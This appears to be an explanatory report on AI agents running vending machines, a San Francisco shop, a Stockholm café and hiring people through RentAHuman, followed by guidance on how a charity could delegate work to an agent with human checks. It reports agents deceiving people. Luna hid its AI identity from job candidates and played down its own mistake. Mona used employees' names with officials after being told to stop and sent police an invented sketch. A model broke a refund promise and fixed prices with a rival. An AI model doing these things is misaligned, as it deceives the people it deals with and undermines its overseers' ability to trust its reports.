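The second version of the test lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI says the agent must deal with hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that each model starts with $500 and that Claude Opus 5's average in July 2026 was $11,182. For earlier models, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports lower scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6.

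Some of this profit came from conduct that a real owner might not want. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. It also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did less price-fixing and also made less money. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep a simple business going for a long time, but not that it treats its customers well.

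Project Vend moved the task into the real world in early 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius. Willison reports in *Project Vend* that the agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, although Anthropic did not make this clear to the agent.

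Claudius lost money. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*, it repeatedly set the wrong prices, invented a payment account and sold tungsten cubes at a loss. On 1 April, it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better search tools, customer records and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also added two more agents, a manager called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius. The business expanded to machines in New York and London. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and MarketNews' *Project Vend* repeats Anthropic's finding that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

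Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the organisation at around the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped most. In MarketNews's summary, Anthropic thinks procedures and price checks helped more than pressure did. The manager was lenient, approving eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused, according to the summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev.

A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* also had an agent as its chief executive, but it still failed. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock. The simulation doesn't include reporters trying to get things for free, which is one reason to be careful about predicting real results from its scores.

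### A shop in San Francisco

In all these cases, people had already decided that the business would be a vending machine or a snack shop. For its next project, Andon Labs rented a shop and, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, told an agent called Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit.

Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*, describes Andon Market, a shop that opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street, an expensive street of boutiques, yoga studios and cafés. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 and a debit card. The three-year lease cost $7,500 a month.

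Luna chose to open a boutique, Andon Market. The shop's home page lists art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and artisan food. It also has an invitation to slow down over a free cup of coffee and the line "We believe in the analog". Luna designed a smiling face as the logo and put it on mugs and sweatshirts, although some of the logos were printed as plain circles.

Luna posted job advertisements and interviewed candidates by phone. It hired two full-time workers before the opening (Fortune, 2026), and the shop had three employees by late April. It also found painters on Yelp, told them over the phone what to do, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Although Luna has no body, it turned an empty unit into a shop that people could visit, through workers it had found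 itself.

Luna sometimes didn't tell candidates that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job, according to Andon Labs' own account, which daily.dev summarises in *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. When one candidate remarked that the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Running the shop went less well than opening it. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for three days. In ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund says Luna then wrote a series of messages playing down the mistake. Luna also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put them on sale in the shop. There were no price labels, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices. Resident's *When AI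 Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop didn't sell tea.

In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision looks reasonable, but Luna was slow to reach it. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and that someone had to remind it. HRKatha (2026) notes that Luna recommended the dismissal and did not carry it out entirely on its own. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs argued that a human manager would probably have acted sooner, which may be true but does not excuse Luna for forgetting the policy.

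### What the shop earned

The founders' early figures were about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. bzh.life gives the loss in the same period as about $13,000, which is the difference between those two figures, so it may leave out rent and wages. It may also count unsold candles as worthless, which would overstate the loss.

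Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent of $7,500 a month is about $247 a day. Staff earn $22 to $24 an hour, so two people each working 40 hours a week at $23 would cost about $263 a day. Rent and wages would therefore come to roughly $510 a day, before the cost of goods. Luna's estimate is about right if "earn" means profit on goods sold, but far too low if it means sales. If the goods cost half of what customers pay, the shop would need about $1,000 in sales a day.

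KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They seem to have been right. In September, Slashdot linked to an account of a visit under a headline that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. A headline about one visit is weak evidence of monthly sales, but iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a similar earlier visit, when the writer was the only customer and found far fewer goods than the website listed. He also reported that the phone worked well and that Luna answered all his questions correctly.

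Many new shops lose money in their first months, and this one was in an expensive location. But it also had publicity that an ordinary boutique could not afford. Its home page calls it the city's first AI-owned boutique and displays the names of the *New York Times*, *USA Today* and NBC News. Some visitors came mainly to see an AI run a shop, and a few probably bought a mug as a souvenir. Its sales therefore reflect both demand for the goods and curiosity about the AI manager. The same stock would probably have sold even less in a shop with a human manager, unless the publicity also put some customers off.

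### Was it an original project?

Luna's concept was conventional. A boutique with candles and art prints is close to the first thing most people would suggest for a street of boutiques. Andon Market was unusual because an agent managed it, which was Andon Labs' decision rather than Luna's. The mildly witty contrast between a shop that praises the analog and the software that runs it also depends on that decision.

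A conventional plan can still be sensible. Boutiques presumably fill the street because shoppers there like them. But to compete with them, Luna needed a good selection, visible prices and reliable opening hours. It had trouble with the selection and the hours, and its shop lacked the price labels that neighbouring shops had.

Luna's shop was a familiar idea, carried out badly in some respects. This fits the choice claim, but it is only one choice by one agent. Andon Labs also steered Luna towards a shop by providing a retail lease and an instruction to make a profit. Luna could have opened a tool library or rented the room out for classes, but an agent with rent to pay has a good reason to pick something known to work. Before anyone signs a lease, Andon Labs could give the same brief to twenty agents and twenty experienced shopkeepers and compare their plans.

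Andon Labs may not need the shop to succeed. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up. That is probably too harsh, because the agent's mistakes are informative and Andon Labs publishes many of them. But an owner who wanted a profit would have stopped the candle orders quickly. The results therefore show what an agent does when people mostly let its mistakes happen. A shop whose owner checked the agent's orders each week might do much better.

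### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, and Business Today (2026) reports that its agent, Mona, sourced the coffee beans, set the prices and hired the staff. Mona ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs had already decided on a café, so the project is evidence about how Mona carries out a project but not about how it would choose one. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, the team told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them.

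Mona was good at paperwork. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet access and obtained permits to handle food and put tables outside. An agent without a body can apply for permits because the work is mostly filling in forms and answering emails. The application for outdoor seating also needed a drawing, and Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona sent the police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen.

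Mona handled the alcohol licensing office worse, writing to officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected a faster reply to a human name. After people told it to stop, it used another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Luna's silence in job interviews had a similar motive, since both agents expected people to cooperate less with an AI.

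Mona also made strange purchases for the café. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers. PC Gamer reports that on some days Mona forgot to order bread, so the café had no sandwiches.

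The missing stove was local knowledge that nobody had written down for the agent, and Andon Labs could have prevented that mistake with a list of the kitchen's equipment. The idea about the oven is harder to excuse, because plenty of text warns against heating whole eggs that way. The list wouldn't have helped with the bread, which Mona knew about and sometimes ordered too much of.

By May, the café had sold more than $5,700 in food and drink, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, which carries an Associated Press report. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the café wasn't necessarily losing money on daily trade. Nor do these figures support the PYMNTS headline that business was booming. The café sold more in its first weeks than Andon Market did, but the two figures cover different periods, and people buy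 coffee far more often than art prints.

### What people supplied

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that it asks "the Board" for help when its tools fail or it is unsure about strategy. Luna wrote the post after someone online asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made. The post gives examples instead, including ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. Logs would be much better evidence, especially since Luna had played down its own scheduling mistake.

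Even if the post is accurate, counting decisions would miss most of what people contributed. The table compares their contributions at the two businesses.

| | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits | Andon Labs signed the lease, and Mona applied for permits |
| Employment | Andon Labs employs the staff and arranges their pay if Luna cancels a shift | Andon Labs employs the baristas |
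| Physical work | Staff open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for theft | Baristas make and serve the coffee |
| Local judgement | The team persuaded Luna to change its weekend staffing | Baristas explained what the kitchen could and couldn't cook |

The first two rows come from institutions and would be much the same for a newly arrived human manager. The last row is more specific to agents, because a human manager would have seen on the first morning that there was no stove.

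### Hiring strangers for single tasks

Luna and Mona worked with regular staff, who learned what their manager tended to get wrong. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets an agent hire a stranger for a single job. The agent can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, and then post a task with a price. The site holds the payment until the task is complete.

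RentAHuman has far more profiles than jobs. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The number was already about 392,000 on 11 February, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026), but only a fraction of those people had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid. A profile shows only that somebody signed up, perhaps out of curiosity.

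Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 public listings on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers, for example to follow a social media account. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 tasks. Some of his searches failed, so the site may have had more listings.

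Nobody has published a reliable count of completed tasks. In February, 37 of the 303 listings were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no hires. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent totals for filled places, which work out to either 0.8% or about 2.4% of those on offer. In May, 404 of the 779 tasks were marked "cancelled". The site's records can also miss work that people did. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

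People do complete some of the tasks. *Hire a human*, an article in *El País* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had actually offered the job to test the website. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason for the walk.

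### Who is behind the tasks

The Budapest sign shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent or a person started a task. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7%, came through connections meant for software. But people can write programs that post listings, and an agent can use the ordinary website through a browser. The site's labels didn't help, since they described all 99 requesters as human.

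The labels had changed somewhat by May, when 676 of the 779 tasks had a human label, 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labelled "other". Users or the site choose these labels, and nobody has verified them. Liteplo told *El País* that most listings come from people who run or use agents, so agents may have written the text of many listings whose purpose came from a person.

Tasks with an agent label more often required someone to do something physical. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each group that had a given feature.

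| | Human label (676 tasks) | Agent or bot label (72 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 44.7 | 75.0 |
| Photo as proof | 35.1 | 56.9 |
| Research fieldwork | 7.8 | 41.7 |
| Work or checks on several occasions | 17.3 | 38.9 |

The pattern makes sense, because an agent that can already write and search benefits most from people who can go places. But the 72 tasks came from 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of the tasks. Without that name, only 8.3% of the agent-labelled tasks required work or checks on several occasions, less than the human figure. YeckehZaare treats the differences as a hypothesis for further study, and they may well reflect the habits of a few users.

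Most of the tasks are short and concrete. The most common categories include marketing campaigns, creative tasks, field research and recruitment. Fewer than half of the May tasks involved any physical action. Some listings were for help with fraud or deception, the main subject of Mehta and Deshkumar's study.

A few of the February listings may have been part of longer projects. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently connected to a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks. Another system posted at least seven listings that paid people to phone organisations and report what they learned to a web address, where software could collect the answers. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell with exact dimensions, explaining, "I need a body". This is the most ambitious of the three, since the design is useful only if someone then builds the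 robot. Mehta and Deshkumar think an agent probably wrote the listing, but they don't report whether anyone delivered the design.

These examples show that an agent can offer a stranger one task from a larger project, but not that an agent thought of the project or that the results were ever combined. Finding out would require following a requester from its original instructions to the finished work. Workers may not know the purpose of their tasks. For example, a person who photographs a glacier for $10, as requested in another listing, may never learn what the picture is for.

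## Delegating an open-ended task to an agent that works through people

A director who gives an agent an open-ended task has to decide which choices to leave to it. Any project involves choosing a goal, planning, directing people, doing the physical work and confirming that it happened. Agents are much better at some of these than others, so the director can give the agent more freedom in those parts of the charity's project.

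| Part of the project | What the agent can do | Who should have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Propose many options | The director, after asking residents |
| Planning | Write and revise the plan | The director, after the worker has checked it against local facts |
| Directing people | Write schedules and instructions, answer questions | The director, on hiring, pay and dismissal |
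| Physical work | Supply information | The person doing the work, who may stop at any time |
| Confirming completion | Collect and compare evidence | Someone who was there and gains nothing from a false report |

People should choose the goal partly because agents that choose freely tend to repeat themselves, as the free periods in the AI Village and the proposals in *IdeaTaste* suggest. The other reason is that even an agent with excellent ideas couldn't settle whether residents would rather have company or working lamps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends that a person specify the values and give repeated feedback when success depends on preference.

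An agent could guess what residents want, but the residents would still need to confirm the guess. In June 2026, people at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in California, created 82 AI representatives and gave them written values. The representatives assessed 35 proposals, and a program used their estimates to allocate $10,000 in ten rounds. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that one representative voted much as its owner would have, and that another owner had to correct a vote. The organisers did not ask people to confirm the final allocation, so nobody knows how well it matched their wishes.

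Agents can take on more of the planning. Recent models solve most planning puzzles whose rules fit in the prompt, and the worker can supply any village hall rules that the prompt leaves out.

A person should set the pay, because workers may not complain when an agent sets it too low. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people worked in the video game Minecraft under a human or an AI manager. Those with an AI manager tolerated lower pay and stayed motivated. A game is very different from a job, but the result is a reason not to treat workers' silence about pay as agreement. Tomašev and his co-authors cite a growing literature linking software managers in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs.

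The people doing the physical work should decide how to do it, because they can see the room. An agent that mistakes a coat hanger for a strap can't be trusted to judge whether a ladder is safe.

Agents are also bad at judging when they have finished. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised progress after a series of technical failures, then stopped 80 minutes early. Payment records can be wrong too. In March 2026, an agent on RentAHuman hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the ocean. According to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, which summarises a Futurism report, people supervised throughout and the system showed a payment, but the man said he had received nothing for two days' work.

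### Following instructions or improving them

The director could expect the charity's part-time worker only to follow the agent's instructions, or also to object, suggest changes and report what she finds.

A worker who only follows instructions passes on the agent's errors. If a message gives the wrong address, she puts up the tables in the wrong place. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking. They worry that in a long chain of delegation, every participant will forward a slightly wrong request because it looks acceptable. Their main concern is chains of AI agents, but they take the idea from research on human organisations.

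A worker who can object supplies knowledge that the agent lacks, as Larissa Schiavo did when she corrected the agents' plans for their San Francisco event. In the earlier calculation, repairing nine in ten errors raised the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Now suppose that the worker notices nine in ten errors but mentions only half of them. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.55% per step, and the chance of success is

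0.9945^100 ≈ 0.58

So much of her value depends on whether she feels able to speak. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI systems at work in healthcare, finance and management. In the five management interviews, people had to explain departing from the system but not following it. A recruiting director said of the AI's recommendation, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." A worker at a chain whose schedules came from software missed talking to managers and colleagues, which had also been a way to ask questions and negotiate exceptions.

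Bank staff also had to explain loan refusals they had not made and often didn't understand. The charity's worker would be in the same position if the agent refused to pay for a resident's taxi. Letting her approve small exceptions herself would help. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the systems were mostly scheduling and decision software, not agents with open-ended goals. But an agent that sends confident instructions all day could easily discourage objections in the same way.

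Permission to object is of little use if the agent can overrule the objection. In an AI Village game, the agents voted out one agent after it had a technical fault. Staff explained that the fault was real, but the agents let the vote stand. Kozobarich reports that one of them recorded the excluded agent as "falsely claiming platform issues". The charity should therefore give the worker a way to stop the project without having to persuade the agent, such as a button that freezes the agent's payment card.

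People who can refuse instructions are also a safeguard against dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people and language models acted on other people's instructions in a dice-reporting game and a tax-reporting game. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, gives the following rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible.

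| | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dice rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and newer models may refuse more often. The human agents also refused even though they could earn a bonus by complying. Their instructions came from other people, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a dishonest request from an AI.

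A more active worker makes the agent harder to evaluate, because her repairs can make a bad plan look good. She may also be wrong, or prefer a project that suits her. A short log of what she changed and why would let the director see both problems. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, similarly recommends a written record of each delegated task, why it was delegated and the results so far.

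### The charity's eight weeks

The director begins with a brief that states the budget, the deadline and what the agent may not do. The prohibitions matter because a vague goal can encourage cheating. In the dice game, 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy. The most effective safeguard was an instruction that specifically forbade cheating in the task. The charity could forbid invented endorsements, messages to residents who haven't agreed to receive them, and promises on the charity's behalf.

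Next, the director collects proposals from several models in separate sessions, so that the agents can't build on one another's ideas as they did with the Global Data Mosaic. Each session starts from a different topic to make the proposals more varied, as in *IdeaTaste*. Three models, five topics such as transport and meals, and four proposals per session would give 60 proposals. The worker and a few residents should add their own proposals before they read the agents' list.

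Many of the 60 will be the same project in different words. The director should group them by what residents would receive, so a "digital repair hub" and a table for mending phones count as one. If 12 different projects remain, a model can search for earlier examples of each. The search should start from the assumption that somebody has already tried the idea, since the experts who searched that way found sources that ordinary reviewers had missed.

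An earlier version of an idea might rule it out in research, but it may be the most useful thing the charity's search finds. For example, the proposal to guarantee neighbours' lifts to hospital resembles schemes that pay for a commuter's taxi home. The people who run those schemes may know how often they have to pay, which is the number the charity most needs for its budget.

The worker then talks to residents in person or by phone. She might ask what happened the last time they had a hospital appointment, because people can often describe a recent problem better than they can judge a plan. Suppose the director picks the guaranteed lifts, the pharmacy repair table and a lunch club that meets when the buses run.

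Each idea gets a two-week pilot with a budget of $200 and a definition of success that the director writes down in advance. Suppose each pilot has a 20% chance of success and the results are independent. All three fail with probability 0.8³, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488

or about 49%. The three pilots cost $600 and leave $4,400 for whatever works. A 90% chance of at least one success would take 11 pilots and $2,200, and one part-time worker could hardly run that many in the time available.

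The 20% is an assumption, and independence is a generous one. Suppose there is an even chance that residents distrust the charity. If they do, every pilot fails, and if they don't, each has a 40% chance. Each pilot still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 0.39

So the pilots should differ in what could make them fail. Three events in the same hall would all suffer if the hall were hard to reach, but lifts, a pharmacy table and a lunch club share fewer weaknesses. The director also shouldn't rely too much on a pilot's success, which may be due to luck or the worker's unpaid hours. This is a reason to release the remaining money in stages.

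| Stage | Project money released | Proof required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2: choosing three ideas | None | The worker's notes from conversations with residents |
| Weeks 3–4: three pilots | $600 | Receipts, a count by someone other than the worker, and calls to several people who took part |
| Weeks 5–6: the best pilot on a larger scale | $1,400 | The same, plus a visit by the director and confirmation from helpers that they received their pay |
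| Weeks 7–8: full scale | Up to $3,000 | A final count, a bank statement that matches the receipts, and the return of unspent money |

The proof that a task is done has to suit the task. A dated photograph can show that the repair table was there, but only the owner can confirm that the lamp works. For a lift, the driver and the passenger can confirm the journey separately, and nobody needs to see a medical letter. A message from the agent that a task is complete should never release money.

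Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend dividing a task until someone can check each piece, and paying only after the check. However, this approach favours whatever is easy to count. A director may fund the lunch club because lunches are easier to count than friendships. The conversations with residents partly correct for this. Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to protect the worker, with compensation if the task is cancelled, so staged payment should apply to project money and not to wages.

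The agent's payment card can enforce part of the schedule. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a human owner who grants it a spending limit for a fixed period and can withdraw the authority early. The charity could set a $200 limit for each pilot, expiring after week four. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from doing something irreversible that costs little or nothing, such as emailing every resident a wrong hospital time, so messages to large groups also need the director's approval.

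### Familiar plans can still do harm

An agent that chooses weak projects will achieve less on its own, whether its aims are good or bad. This is only limited reassurance about safety, because someone with a harmful goal could supply the idea and have the agent find workers, write their instructions and pay them. Luna's hiring showed that an agent can already do much of this.

A plan can also be harmful without being original. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings they found on RentAHuman into six classes, including account fraud, impersonation and social media manipulation. These are all old schemes, and the median price was $25 per worker.

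Conventional plans can also do harm when everyone means well. To run the guaranteed lifts, the agent needs a list of older people and the times they will be away from home. If it puts the list in a shared folder that anyone can open, a burglar could use it. A reviewer who looked only for strange or ambitious ideas would probably approve this plan. The director should also check what information the agent collects, and whether a volunteer will be alone with a vulnerable person.

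### Workers who see one piece of a project

A worker can object to a bad plan only if she knows enough about it. Lik-Hang Lee, a researcher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, uses the term "shadow boss" for an AI agent that divides work into tiny physical acts without explaining their purpose. El Español's *El 'shadow boss'* (2026) illustrates this with Pedro, an invented worker. He follows instructions on his augmented-reality glasses to walk 200 metres, take a package from a locker and leave it on a bench. He earns $2.10 and learns nothing about the contents, the sender or the recipient.

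Couriers also carry parcels without knowing what is inside, but their customer is normally a person or company that someone can question or sue. Pedro has nobody to ask, and because each of his steps looks harmless, he has no particular reason to refuse.

Marketplaces could screen listings for obvious abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Rules applied to one listing at a time would also miss a harmful project split into ordinary errands.

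Agents don't yet seem to hire strangers on a large scale through the bigger marketplaces. Hayden Brown, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Upwork, says clients' agents have posted jobs for people without much success so far (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). She expects demand from agents to grow.

Telling workers the purpose of a task also improves the work. Suppose the charity's agent hires a driver to wait outside a house at nine o'clock, and nobody comes out. If she knows she is the backup for a hospital lift, she will knock, and phone the charity if nobody answers. Otherwise, she may leave after ten minutes.

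### Disclosing that the employer is an AI

People should know when they are working for an agent, so that they understand it can't see the room and may have forgotten yesterday's conversation. Agents have a reason to hide this, because disclosing it could put candidates off, and Luna left it out of some interviews for that reason. Workers on RentAHuman couldn't rely on the site's labels to identify agents either, because the site labeled nearly every requester as human.

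Disclosure may also make workers more willing to refuse a bad instruction. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, cites a 2024 paper by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors*. If that finding holds for agents like Luna, workers are more likely to follow unethical instructions from an agent they believe is human. Disclosure has limits, since the Minecraft players accepted lower pay even though the game identified their manager as an AI program.

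The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty falls on the supplier, so a charity that uses an agent should also have its own rule. Each job offer could state that an AI wrote it, name the charity, explain the task's purpose and give the phone number of someone who can change or cancel the task.

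### Who is legally responsible

The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be guilty of a crime or owe anyone wages. This causes little difficulty for most of the charity's project, because the charity employs the worker and signs for the hall. It therefore has the duties of an employer and a tenant, no matter what software wrote the messages.

It is less clear what happens when an agent makes a promise. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace*, legal advice for US employers, raises the question of whether an agent with a company email address could bind the company to an agreement about an employee's leave, as a human representative could. It also advises employers to hold the employee who deployed an agent responsible for its work, even if the agent is above that employee on the organisational chart. This is sensible only if the employee can correct or stop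 the agent. Otherwise the employee is like the bank staff who had to explain refusals they couldn't change.

Crime raises harder problems, because guilt often depends on what someone knew or intended. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that UK law can punish a person who encourages or assists a crime as if they had committed it, provided they intended to encourage or assist. In one case, the court held that a husband's reply of "oh goody" to someone who says they intend to kill his wife is enough to count as encouragement.

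Suppose the director gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent hires a stranger to collect parcels that turn out to be stolen. The director didn't intend a theft, and the stranger didn't know about one. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for another is generally not guilty, and the responsibility falls on whoever used them. Here that would be the AI agent, which the law can't punish. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines that nobody fully controls.

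In a related case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in 2021 in the grounds of a royal residence, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not decide whether the AI was culpable. Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

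To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. He would also hold developers liable for serious public harm. Strict liability is easier to justify for users than for workers, because the user chose the agent, set its limits and could have read its messages, while the worker saw only one errand. It might make workers warier of anonymous tasks, but it could also punish the person who knew the least.

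Not knowing the whole plan doesn't excuse a worker who can see that her task is wrong. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often expect human subordinates to question or refuse illegal and unethical orders, even from a superior with real authority. A driver told to take a resident's bank card should refuse and call the charity, whether the director or the agent gave the instruction.
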